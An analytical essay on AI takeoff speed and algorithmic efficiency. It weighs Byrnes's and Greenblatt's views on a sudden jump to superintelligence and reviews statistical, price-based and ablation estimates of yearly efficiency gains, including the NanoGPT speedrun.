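Byrnes bases the guess on reasoning in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). That post is mainly about running an AI, not training one, and Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming card of January 2023 would be enough. The estimate assumes that people already know how to build the AI and have spent a few years making it more efficient. If those years came after the first human-level system, there would be a period when such systems existed but needed larger machines, as Greenblatt predicts. Byrnes avoids this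 in the 2025 argument by placing most of the efficiency work earlier, when the method still looks irrelevant.

Memory could be an obstacle too. A commenter assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of an RTX 5090 gaming card. The new algorithm might need far less than one byte per synapse, but nobody can say how much less without knowing the algorithm.

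Byrnes does have a good reply to anyone who rules out the figure by projecting from LLMs, which is that performance scales with compute differently for different kinds of algorithms. Researchers measured different curves for LSTMs and transformers in 2020, and those two designs resemble each other far more than either resembles a brain. LLM trends therefore don't rule out an algorithm that needs 1,000 times less compute, though this argument gives no reason to expect one.

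### Why so little work would remain

Byrnes's most unusual claim is that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate an impressive system from a superintelligent one. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, LLMs cross the same gap after millions of person-years. Byrnes's standard for "impressive" is fairly high. A method meets it once it helps with AI research, opens up a huge new market or convinces many people that it leads to AGI. LLMs met this standard long ago. Until the new method does, Byrnes expects it to resemble probabilistic programming today, which has enthusiasts, a few niche uses and little attention from anyone else.

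Byrnes argues that even a crude LLM produces readable text because it copies what people have written. A half-finished system that learns from scratch will look much worse than the LLMs anyone can already use. By the time it can do valuable work that LLMs can't, it must be able to learn unfamiliar subjects by itself, and Byrnes sees no reason why that ability would stop at the human level. The developers could then add more artificial neurons, run the system faster, or make a million copies that share what they learn. Byrnes doesn't rule out a single training run in which a system becomes able to do such work and surpasses the human level within the same week.

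In the 2026 interview Byrnes compared the parts of the new algorithm to a heat-resistant tile that is essential for a spacecraft but useless on an aeroplane. An aircraft company would ignore the tile, and AI companies might likewise dismiss a real advance because it doesn't improve LLMs.

As LLMs get better, a new method has to achieve more before anyone notices it, so there is less warning. But the new method also adds less when it overtakes them. Byrnes can still predict a large jump only if he holds that LLMs will remain poor at certain things however much they improve. The claim about thirty person-years therefore depends heavily on the claim about what LLMs lack.

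Greenblatt checked the AlphaZero comparison using figures for AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program. In about a day of training, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. Allowing for some distortion in those figures, Greenblatt estimated that moving from skilled amateur to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more compute, if developers redesigned the system for each scale. Computer chess and Go as a whole took many years to pass through the human range.

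An extra 300x would be a serious obstacle for a small group. If human-level training took ten H100s two weeks, superhuman training would take 3,000 of them for the same time. A large AI company could easily manage that, because the total would be 6×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what GPT-4 used. So if Byrnes is right about the compute needed for human-level training, Greenblatt's multiplier, even if correct, would mainly affect who gets to superintelligence first and would do little to delay it.

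Go may also be too easy a case. A program can play millions of games against itself at no risk, and the rules decide who won. A commenter on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* pointed out that few other subjects are like that, so AI should improve more slowly elsewhere. Byrnes answered that the post's comparison was only about how LLMs get their abilities. But *Foom & Doom 1* does use AlphaZero to argue for fast progress, so the objection applies there.

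### The missing bottleneck

A gradualist who reasons like Christiano would say that speed, scale and copying can all come early, and that developers could use them to compensate for a weak algorithm. These advantages would then contribute to progress before AI reaches human level, leaving less to add afterwards. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient, because progress is slow only if something is slow to fix. This is the reason for challenging gradualists to name the bottleneck.

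Greenblatt's candidate is inefficiency. Another is missing ideas, such as the rest of the twenty innovations in the argument from evolution. Byrnes's estimate limits how many could be missing. If the total was 30 person-years, ten remaining ideas could take only three person-years each on average, while two could take fifteen each. Byrnes thinks most of the ideas would be in place before the system did anything impressive. He thinks the rest would come easily because, once people understood the outline, they could look up the missing tricks in the something like 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have published on the details of the brain. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely.

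The outside world is a third possible source of delay. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and even a very intelligent scientist can't know the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Byrnes accepts this, and says that the first superintelligence would not know everything but would learn very fast. It could master a subject such as cryptocurrency in a day of reading and practice, and run a great many experiments at once. Slow experiments could delay what the AI does with its ability to learn, such as developing new medicines or machines, but Byrnes's figure of 0 to 2 years refers to the time it takes to acquire that ability.

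None of these candidates is clearly right, but Byrnes's failure to find a bottleneck is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because people often don't discover what will slow a project until they try it. Greenblatt's suggestion has an advantage because inefficiency has been an obstacle for the AI systems people have built.

### What Byrnes kept from the 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange from 2008. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools until it can take over the world. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968 and also showed hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had meant these inventions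 to speed up the team's own work, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need not only a few key insights but also "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that could let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", where quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

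Byrnes's version needs only the lumpy design. The difference is easy to see in a formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Self-improvement makes takeoff fast by increasing optimisation power, as AI systems join in the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to fall instead. Once people have the right algorithm, each improvement is easy, so progress is fast even if the research effort stays the same. AI that is good at AI research would shorten the process further, but Byrnes thinks the important part would be over by then, because the AI would also be competent in every other field.

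Byrnes's position is harder to refute than Yudkowsky's in one respect. Evidence that AI systems improve themselves slowly would count against Yudkowsky's takeoff, which is driven by self-improvement, but not against Byrnes's, which follows from a human discovery.

### A new algorithm without a jump

Even a revolutionary algorithm might produce no jump. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests that companies will turn to new approaches when LLMs stop improving with scale, and that progress will then resume from the same point at about the same rate. It describes earlier inventions as having allowed scaling to continue after an older method reached its limit. Byrnes would say that this describes inventions within one family of algorithms.

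The same essay estimates how long the wait might be. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that the wait exceeds another t years is

T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. Setting t to 9 gives 9/18, or 50%, so there is an even chance of an equally important invention within nine years. Setting t to 3 gives 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of one within three years. For something as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after 16. The method is crude, and it doesn't estimate how much efficiency the invention would add. Still, its results are close to Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years.

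Investors have also begun to fund the search. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long argued for designs loosely inspired by the brain. His JEPA learns to predict a compressed, abstract version of its data instead of each word or pixel. Billions in investment may bring a discovery sooner. The discovery is also less likely to come from a small, unnoticed group, because companies that have invested that much have strong reason to exploit an early, partial success.

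### Why an average rate can't settle the question

Progress of several-fold a year might seem to show that AI improves in small steps, but an average can't show that. Suppose AI is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, and that 20 improvements close the gap in 6.3 years, with one every 3.8 months. The improvements might all be the same size, about 1.41x:

1.41^20 ≈ 1,000

Or nineteen of them might be worth only 1.1x each, with one large discovery worth about 163x:

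1.1^19 × 163 ≈ 6.1 × 163 ≈ 1,000

Both histories average 3x a year, since 3^6.3 is also about 1,000. They look very different to someone living through them. The table shows the case in which the large discovery comes last.

| Time elapsed | Improvements so far | Total gain, equal steps | Total gain, one big step at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 years | 10 | 32x | 2.6x |
| 6.0 years | 19 | 710x | 6.1x |
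| 6.3 years | 20 | 1,000x | 1,000x |

In the uneven history, a forecaster at year six would have seen efficiency grow 1.35x a year. At that rate, the remaining 163x gap would take another 17 years to close, but it closes in under four months. If the large discovery came first, the forecaster could instead overestimate future growth. After three years, they would calculate an average of 6.6x a year, although efficiency was by then growing only 1.35x a year.

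Real averages can hide this kind of unevenness. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.5x a year. Its small-scale tests of key innovations accounted for less than 10x of that gain. Averages are even harder to interpret when the gain from an improvement depends on scale, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of such improvements as weak evidence against projecting past rates into the future.

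A list of the size and date of each past improvement would help much more. If the largest were 2x or 3x, a sudden 163x jump would look unlikely for LLMs. Byrnes could still answer that the list covers only LLMs and has no bearing on an algorithm nobody has found.

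## Statistical estimates of yearly efficiency gains

Researchers can estimate the average yearly gain from records of published models, even though nobody has a complete list of past improvements with their sizes and dates. Many of these records include a release date, a test result and an estimate of the training compute. The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time.

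Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated efficiency gains in image recognition. They retrained popular designs that came after AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and measured how much compute each needed to match its performance. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. Hernandez and Brown suggested that gains of only 2x every five years would be a clear sign of a slowdown.

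Estimates of yearly efficiency gains depend heavily on which performance level the researcher picks as the target. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with a modest increase in compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. If it is hard, early models might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* puts the effect of this choice at around a factor of ten.

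### The 2024 estimate for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted one equation to all their models at once, so they didn't have to choose a target. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, and 231 of these had the date, loss, model size and amount of training data they needed.

Their equation starts from a scaling law that treats size and data separately:

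L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. L and E are the loss and the irreducible loss, as before, and the other letters are constants. To add algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date, Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

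D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. A model from a later year therefore performs like a larger model trained on more data in the reference year.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) each year, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln(2)/(a+b) years. The central fitted values are about 0.06 for a and 0.90 for b, which gives yearly growth of e^0.96, or 2.6x, and a halving time of 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many resampled versions of their data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This corresponds to yearly growth of 2.7x, with an interval from 1.8x to 6.3x. People usually round the 2.7x to 3x.

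The split between a and b means little because the data can't separate them. When one is high in a resampled fit, the other tends to be low. The equation also can't show whether an algorithm uses data better or the data itself is better.

A more serious problem is that the equation treats all developers as having the same algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that differences between developers can bias the estimate. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the fit credits compute with some of the gains from algorithms, and the estimated rate is too low. The estimated rate is too high if developers with little compute make up for it with better algorithms. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. After an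 update to the data, Epoch AI also gives a much wider interval for the 2024 result, 1.5x to 64x a year.

The data end in 2023, and companies' own records of training loss suggest that the pace changed in 2026. Later estimates are mostly higher. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4x a year. He offered no calculation, but he could see his company's unpublished results. Epoch AI's best guess is 10x a year for all of training, including the stages after pretraining. It is a judgement based on several studies whose error bars together run from about 1.1x to 300x.

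Epoch AI gets a lower figure, 2x to 5x a year, by comparing two models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but scored far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. At 10x a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone changed enough to explain a gain that large, and suspects that better data accounts for much of the improvement.

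### Why catching up is faster

The highest estimates describe catch-up progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, analyzed models released from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It used an index that averages ten benchmarks, or standard tests for AI. For each of several index scores, it drew a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the yearly rate for that score.

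The median of these rates is 16x a year. The 60x in the title is rounded from a mean of 57x, which gives more weight to the scores the author considered more informative. The median is the safer figure, because a single line has a large effect on the mean. That line, for an index score of 45, is based on six record-setting models within seven months and gives a rate of about 30,000x a year. Without it, the weighted mean falls to about 25x, while the median hardly changes. The author's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

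Estimates can also show very fast gains when two companies release similar models close together. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or a 244-million-fold gain, in a year. But the gap reflected the companies' different choices about how to spend their compute, rather than a month of efficiency progress at OpenAI.

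Several things make catching up easier than moving ahead. A follower can distil an existing model or use it to write training data, and it knows that the goal is reachable. The first company to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed, as many people believe xAI did with Grok 3, and this makes the next model look like a great advance in efficiency. Later models may also have been trained more for the benchmarks, or may do more of their computation when they answer a question, which doesn't count as training compute.

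Frontier progress is harder to measure. To measure it directly, someone would have to train a model with 2023 methods until it matched the best model of 2026, and record how much compute that took. No company will pay for this, so researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, or fit an equation like the one above.

The right yearly rate for calculating a waiting time depends on the question. Suppose the first system to match top human experts needs 1,000 times the brain's computation. The catch-up rate applies to how soon a small group could train an equally capable system with a thousandth of the compute, because the group can learn from the first system. At 16x a year, the wait would be two and a half years. A rate like the 2.7x of Ho and colleagues is more suitable for estimating how soon an AI could learn as efficiently as a person without copying an earlier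 AI, and the wait would then be seven years. Many developers could therefore have equally capable systems well before anyone reached brain-level efficiency without such copying.

### What falling prices measure

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price falls 47% a quarter, or about 13x a year. In their clearest example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents.

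Prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at about 75x a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7x a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra while it has no competitors, then loses that premium as others catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* supports this explanation, because its price data show smaller and more even falls for open-licence models than for all models together. Many firms can offer the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run.

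In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5x to 10x a year. They tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms by looking only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware. This left about 3x a year. Hardware accounts for about 1.3x, and dividing the total by both factors leaves roughly 1.2x to 2.4x a year for competition and other market effects.

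Even the 3x figure includes gains from distillation and from training small models for longer than usual, which takes more compute during training but less when the model runs.

Buyers may see prices fall by far less than 13x. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiled 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The price of an unchanged model fell only 1.1x a year over 2025 and 2026, and the price at constant quality fell 2.1x. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, used more tokens as each token got cheaper. These results are compatible with Roodman and Bye's, which followed the cheapest model for each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. But Zhu's yearly rate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. It changed by a factor of about 1.6 when benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training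 data were left out, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

| Source | Quantity | Period | Method | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | Retraining later designs | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | 2012–2023 | Equation fitted to 231 models | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models at a fixed score, without hardware gains | 2024–2025 | Price trends | 3.2x (1.5x–6.8x) |
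| Amodei | Overall algorithmic progress | Early 2025 | Informed guess | 4x |
| MIRI | Training compute to catch up with a score | 2023–2025 | Lines through record-setting models | 16x median, 57x weighted mean |
| Epoch AI | All training compute for a fixed capability | Recent years | Judgement from several studies | 10x (2x–50x) |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of a given score | 2023–2026 | Prices and benchmark scores | 13x |
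| Zhu | Posted price at constant quality | 2025–2026 | Price index for the market | 2.1x |

The estimates for pretraining and for running open models are both around 3x a year, but they measure different things and have wide intervals. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) focused mainly on running costs and combined four estimates into one of 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x.

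Tadepalli also compared these efficiency gains with the growth in research effort. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have risen about 2.4x a year. On these figures, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient. If the gain per doubling is more than 2x, AI systems that did the research themselves could in principle keep speeding up their own progress with no extra chips or people, provided they also became able to do enough kinds of research work. Progress would slow down if the gain were less than 2x.

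In Tadepalli's simulations, self-sustaining acceleration happens in 49% of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. It happens in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Whether progress stays gradual therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly rate is 2x or 5x, which is disputed. The simulations don't account for a shortage of compute for experiments, which could slow progress even if the rate is high.

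### Why a fitted trend can't show that progress was smooth

In the equation used by Ho and colleagues, a and b are constants and there is no term for a jump, so fitting it to any set of data will produce a steady yearly rate. That rate is not evidence of steady progress, because the equation assumes progress is steady.

An extreme example makes this clear. Suppose efficiency doesn't change at all for five years, rises 1,000x overnight, then stays the same for another five. An analyst has observations spread evenly over the ten years and fits a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency. For a single step halfway through, the standard least-squares method gives a slope of 1.5 times the step divided by the length of the period:

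1.5 × ln(1,000) / 10 = 1.04

A slope of 1.04 means growth of e^1.04, or 2.8x a year. The analyst would report almost the same rate as Ho and colleagues, even though efficiency never improved gradually. The line would fit fairly well, accounting for 75% of the variation in the data.

Ho and colleagues' equation accounted for about 91% of the variation in results that they had held back from the fit. Much of that variation comes from differences in model size and data, so the close fit doesn't show that progress was smooth. They also tried equations in which α and β change over time, so that newer methods gain more from extra compute, and these did about as well, at 88% to 91%. The data therefore can't distinguish a steady supply of inventions from a few changes that became more valuable as training runs grew. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the gains to two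 changes.

They tested for a change of pace by splitting the data at a chosen year and allowing a different rate before and after it, repeating this for every year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after the split in each case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and that their method might miss a smaller one. However, the method tests for a lasting change in the rate, and a jump can leave the rate unchanged, as in the example above, where progress is zero before and after the thousandfold gain.

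Their analysis of the transformer comes closer to testing for jumps. They added a term that lets every transformer have a lower loss than other designs of the same size, date and training data. They estimated that the transformer's advantage was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. If efficiency improves 2.7x a year, a 7.2x gain equals about two years of progress, and even a 45.7x gain equals less than four.

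This is some evidence against very large jumps in language models before 2024, since the transformer was the most important new design of the period. But the term assumes that the transformer's advantage hardly depends on scale. If the advantage grows with compute, a single average for the whole data set could be far too low for the largest training runs. The term also measures only a jump that the researchers already knew about.

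### What a test for jumps would need

A better test would start with an equation that allows jumps without naming them in advance. For example:

ln(efficiency at time t) = r × t + (sum of all jumps up to time t)

Here r is the smooth yearly rate, and each jump has a date and a size, also on a logarithmic scale. Researchers would fit the equation with and without jumps, then compare how well each version predicts models left out of the fit, because extra terms always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them. If the version with jumps predicted better, the sizes of the jumps would show how uneven progress had been.

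The data would also have to be much better, with precise dates and frequent observations, because a method that takes three years to spread through the published record will look like three years of gradual progress. The transformer appeared in 2017, but researchers kept publishing other designs, which make up more than half of the models that Ho and colleagues used. A test for jumps should follow the best method available at each date, including methods that companies were using in secret.

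Each method also needs training runs of several sizes to show whether its gain depends on scale. The comparison should use the same test and comparable training data for all the models, and count all their compute, including that of any larger model that helped train them.

Finally, the measurements must be precise enough to detect a jump of the size in question. The top of the interval for the transformer is 14 times the bottom. With that much uncertainty, a 2x improvement would be very hard to tell from no improvement, but a sudden 1,000x gain should stand out if the equation had a term for it.

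The effect of a particular innovation is hard to measure from published models, because companies usually change the algorithm, the data and the amount of compute at the same time. Ho and colleagues recommend experiments instead, since a researcher can train two models that differ in only one respect and compare them.

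## Experiments that separate one improvement from another

Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments on several of the best-known changes made to language models between 2012 and 2023, hoping to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over that period. In these experiments, called ablations, they started from a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

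The test model had only 3.6 million parameters. The target loss was 5.3, or a perplexity of about 200, so the models were still poor at predicting text when they were compared.

| Improvement | What it changes | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The formula artificial neurons apply to their input | 1.17x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44x |
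| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for adjusting parameters during training | 1.67x |
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after | How the model keeps its internal signals in range | 1.87x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes over time | Under 1.05x |

None of these gains reached 2x, and their combined effect was smaller than their product. If the separate gains multiplied, undoing everything in the table except the change from SGD to AdamW would have made the model 3.55x less efficient. It actually made the model 1.33x less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing an improvement to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run far worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. A forecaster who multiplies the gains claimed in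 separate papers will overestimate progress for the same reason.

The measured total was 7.9x, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These raised the total to about 76x, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

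### How one switch can look like years of progress

The missing gains could have come from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. Suppose a company has an old training method and a new one, and each follows the usual scaling law with the same irreducible loss, E:

Old method: L = E + A/C^0.10

New method: L = E + B/C^0.13

To match a new-method run of C FLOP, the old method needs some larger amount, C_old. Setting the two losses equal gives

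A/C_old^0.10 = B/C^0.13

so C_old is proportional to C^1.3, and the compute multiplier, C_old/C, is proportional to C^0.3. Each tenfold increase in compute doubles the multiplier, because 10^0.3 is about 2. If the two exponents were equal, the multiplier would be the same at every scale.

Suppose the company switches methods when its largest run is 10^20 FLOP, a scale at which the new method gives a 10x efficiency gain. It never improves its algorithm again, but the compute it uses per run grows 4x a year.

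| Years after the switch | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiplier over the old method | Multiplier over last year's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10^20 | 10x | 10x |
| 1 | 4×10^20 | 15x | 1x |
| 2 | 1.6×10^21 | 23x | 1x |
| 3 | 6.4×10^21 | 35x | 1x |
| 4 | 2.6×10^22 | 53x | 1x |
| 5 | 1×10^23 | 80x | 1x |

An analyst who compares each model with the old method will report that efficiency grew 1.5x a year for five years, while one who compares it with the previous year's method will report no progress after the switch. The second analyst is right that no new ideas came after the switch. A university laboratory limited to 10^18 FLOP gains only 2.5x in efficiency from the same switch.

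Gundlach and colleagues describe a real case in which the rate of improvement depends on the baseline. As mixture-of-experts transformers are trained with growing amounts of compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% each year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't rise at all if that advantage is a constant 2x.

### The transformer and the Chinchilla correction

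To test whether the improvements help more at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9x as much compute as the modern transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29x as much to reach 4.4. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for an early-style transformer, so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, as in the example above. Adding the later improvements raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, so together they gave about the same advantage at every scale tested.

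The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, and used this rule to train Chinchilla.

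Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and derived a formula for how much compute the older rule wastes. The formula puts the waste at a factor of about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3×10^22 and 9x at 2×10^23. The mistake wasted very little compute in small runs, which may be why it took two years to find. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter, and could hardly have found it earlier because the search required many huge training runs.

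The first version of the study, from November 2025, extrapolated these results to 2×10^23 FLOP, which it took as the compute frontier of 2025. There the two changes accounted for 91% of the total gain. A revised version stops at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the figure it uses for 2023, and has a total of 3,360x. Of this, the transformer contributes 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. The two large changes make up 88% on a logarithmic scale:

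ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 0.88

The transformer alone accounts for 72%. Ho and colleagues had estimated its share at about 20%, using an equation that allowed the transformer's advantage to vary only slightly with scale.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

These totals depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the first author of the 2024 estimate, accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of the measured gain. But it objects that the first version drew conclusions about 10^23 FLOP from LSTM runs of under 10^17 FLOP, and that the strength of scale dependence might change with scale.

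Small errors in the exponents also change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to about 36,000x. The two changes accounted for most of the total across that range, so their share is much more reliable than the total itself.

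LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. However, the models processed passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that longer passages may favour the transformer.

Mixture-of-experts designs could be a third scale-dependent change. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2x gain from them. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but either would further increase the share of the total that comes from scale-dependent changes.

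It is less certain that the statistical estimates contain the mistake shown in the worked example. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that Ho and colleagues had data on many transformers of different sizes and dates. If later models with the same compute were no better, their equation should in principle have shown no progress after the switch. In practice, compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the equation cannot easily separate their effects.

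### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, so they couldn't measure the effect of improvements in data. An experiment published in September 2026 measured it by combining model recipes and datasets from different years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful text. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, six years of improvements in data gave a 12.0x gain, and six years of improvements in recipes gave a 3.7x gain.

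Multiplying these gains would give 44x, but the newest recipe and dataset together were only 1.57x a year better than the oldest pair, or 15x over six years. Progress was also uneven. The Pile, a large and varied dataset, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the test used mostly simple multiple-choice questions and the Pile included patents, court opinions and computer code.

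The use of test questions also helps explain why data seems so important here but minor in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, who put its contribution at 3x at most. They measured loss on a fixed body of text, and carefully chosen educational web pages can make a model much better at answering questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

The experimenters warned that a small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it can't hold much, and that a large model has room to spare and may do better with more text of lower average quality. The gain from selecting data carefully could therefore shrink at the frontier.

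The other warning is that much research on model design makes larger runs possible rather than reducing the compute that small ones need. As runs grow, training can become unstable, and memory and the connections between chips become bottlenecks. A method that solves one of these problems might save no compute at 10^19 FLOP, so it would have a multiplier of 1x by this measure, even if a run of 10^26 FLOP would fail without it.

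### The NanoGPT speedrun

A test for jumps needs a dated list of improvements with the size of each, and neither study provides one. The best public example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset in the least time, using eight H100 chips. The model is the size of GPT-2's smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Each record is a new version of the training program, and anyone can read the code.

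METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, with help from an AI coding tool. In that time 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a gain of 31x. The first record is the starting point, so the average gain over the other 76 was about 4.6%:

31^(1/76) = 1.046

Some early gains were much larger. The log kept by the project, *modded-nanogpt*, gives these times for the first five records:

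| Record | Time (minutes) | Main change | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Starting point | – |
| 2 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 1.43x |
| 3 | 24.9 | Muon optimizer | 1.26x |
| 4 | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon | 1.12x |
| 5 | 15.2 | Several changes, including a new activation function | 1.47x |

Record 12 brought another 30% speedup by adopting a newly released library, FlexAttention. METR rates Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters, as a breakthrough, and developers have since used it in large Chinese models such as Kimi K2. Yet Muon contributed less than the tuning and borrowed methods of record 2. Across the whole contest, METR attributes about 21x of the 31x speedup to shallow and moderate ideas. Because speedups multiply, that leaves only about 1.5x for the deeper ones.

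Even with small steps, progress was uneven over time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near that time until July, then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months.

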